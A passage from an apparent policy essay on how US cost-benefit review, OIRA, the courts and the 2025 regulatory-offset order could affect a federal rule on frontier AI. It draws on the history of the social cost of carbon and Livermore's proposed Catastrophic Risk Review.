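The closest precedent for an official price on a disputed danger is the social cost of carbon, the government's estimate of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. In 2007 a federal appeals court faulted a fuel-economy rule whose authors had, in effect, valued lower emissions at zero. The Obama administration then set up a working group to produce a single figure for all agencies. It has changed with each president since:

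| Year | Main value per ton | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $21 | First common figure, counting harm worldwide at a 3% discount rate |
| 2017 | $1 to $7 | Harm in the United States only, at discount rates of 7% and 3% |
| 2021 | $51 | Harm worldwide again, at 3% |
| 2023 | $190 | Environmental Protection Agency estimate with newer research and a 2% rate |
| 2025 | None | Trump disbanded the working group and withdrew its estimates |

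The values for the social cost of carbon are in different years' dollars, but inflation explains little of the change. Most of it comes from the choice of discount rate and whether to count harm abroad, and the versions of Circular A-4 differ on the same two choices. Republican-led states sued over the Biden administration's figure, and the next administration dropped it.

Even so, agencies used the figure in dozens of rules, and the government had to state its assumptions where critics could see them. Officials could also cite the figure when asked what a ton of emissions was worth.

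An official value for AI risk would probably be less stable than the one for carbon emissions. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion if the government counts only Americans, and about 24 times as much if it counts everyone at the same value per statistical life. Climate models can also link a ton of carbon dioxide to a change in temperature, but nobody has a comparable model that links an audit to a change in the risk of catastrophe.

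### Review that starts too late

Federal cost-benefit review starts only once an agency has decided to regulate. According to Livermore, agencies make that decision in response to lawsuits, Congress, the White House, interest groups, and often accidents in the news. None of these involves a formal test of where a rule would do the most good, and judges generally won't fault an agency for working on one problem when a rule on another would have brought larger benefits.

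This arrangement would do little harm if agencies regulated everything they could, because review would only have to block the bad rules. Livermore calls that picture of agencies a caricature, since they are short of money and staff and often leave dangers unregulated. Better methods for valuing catastrophes therefore help mainly with risks already on an agency's agenda.

Livermore's proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would bring the figures in earlier. OIRA would lead it with a group from other agencies, and the public would have at least one chance to suggest risks and responses. The first round would work through a backlog of neglected dangers, and later rounds would update the list. Livermore points to a review under Obama that required agencies to look for existing rules worth revising and led to substantial savings. He also says OIRA could build on its experience with the working group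 on the social cost of carbon, although a new president can easily end such an effort, as happened to that group. OIRA is already overstretched, so he thinks the White House should ask Congress for more money first.

If an agency proposed a frontier AI rule, a weak cost-benefit analysis probably wouldn't stop it. Susan Dudley, who ran OIRA under George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdraw about 6% of the rules they submit and that OIRA sends back fewer than 1%. Many analyses are a few pages of general discussion that staff write after settling the rule's main features, which leaves OIRA little to review. When a president badly wants a rule, OIRA rarely blocks it. The economists Robert Hahn and Paul Tetlock surveyed the evidence in 2008 and concluded that economic analysis had had little effect on regulatory decisions.

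Courts are a greater threat, because opponents challenge most major rules and win about 30% of the time. But judges usually rule on procedure or on whether the agency had legal authority. They can also strike down a rule as "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice the agency must give a sensible reason for each choice in its analysis. Sunstein has suggested that even a $600 million rule to prevent a financial crisis could survive without a dollar estimate of its benefits. An AI rule might survive too if the agency explained why it could not reliably estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

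Courts could become less deferential to agencies' economic analysis. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. That practice concerned legal authority, but judges who defer less to agencies on that may also defer less on economic analysis.

A limit on regulatory costs could be a bigger obstacle than either OIRA or the courts. In January 2025, Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and to offset the costs of new rules by removing old ones. Under the order, an agency can't offset a new rule's costs with its benefits, so an estimate of trillions of dollars in avoided deaths would not help. The order exempts rules that serve a national security function, and an agency might have a better chance of getting a frontier AI rule through by arguing that the rule qualifies.
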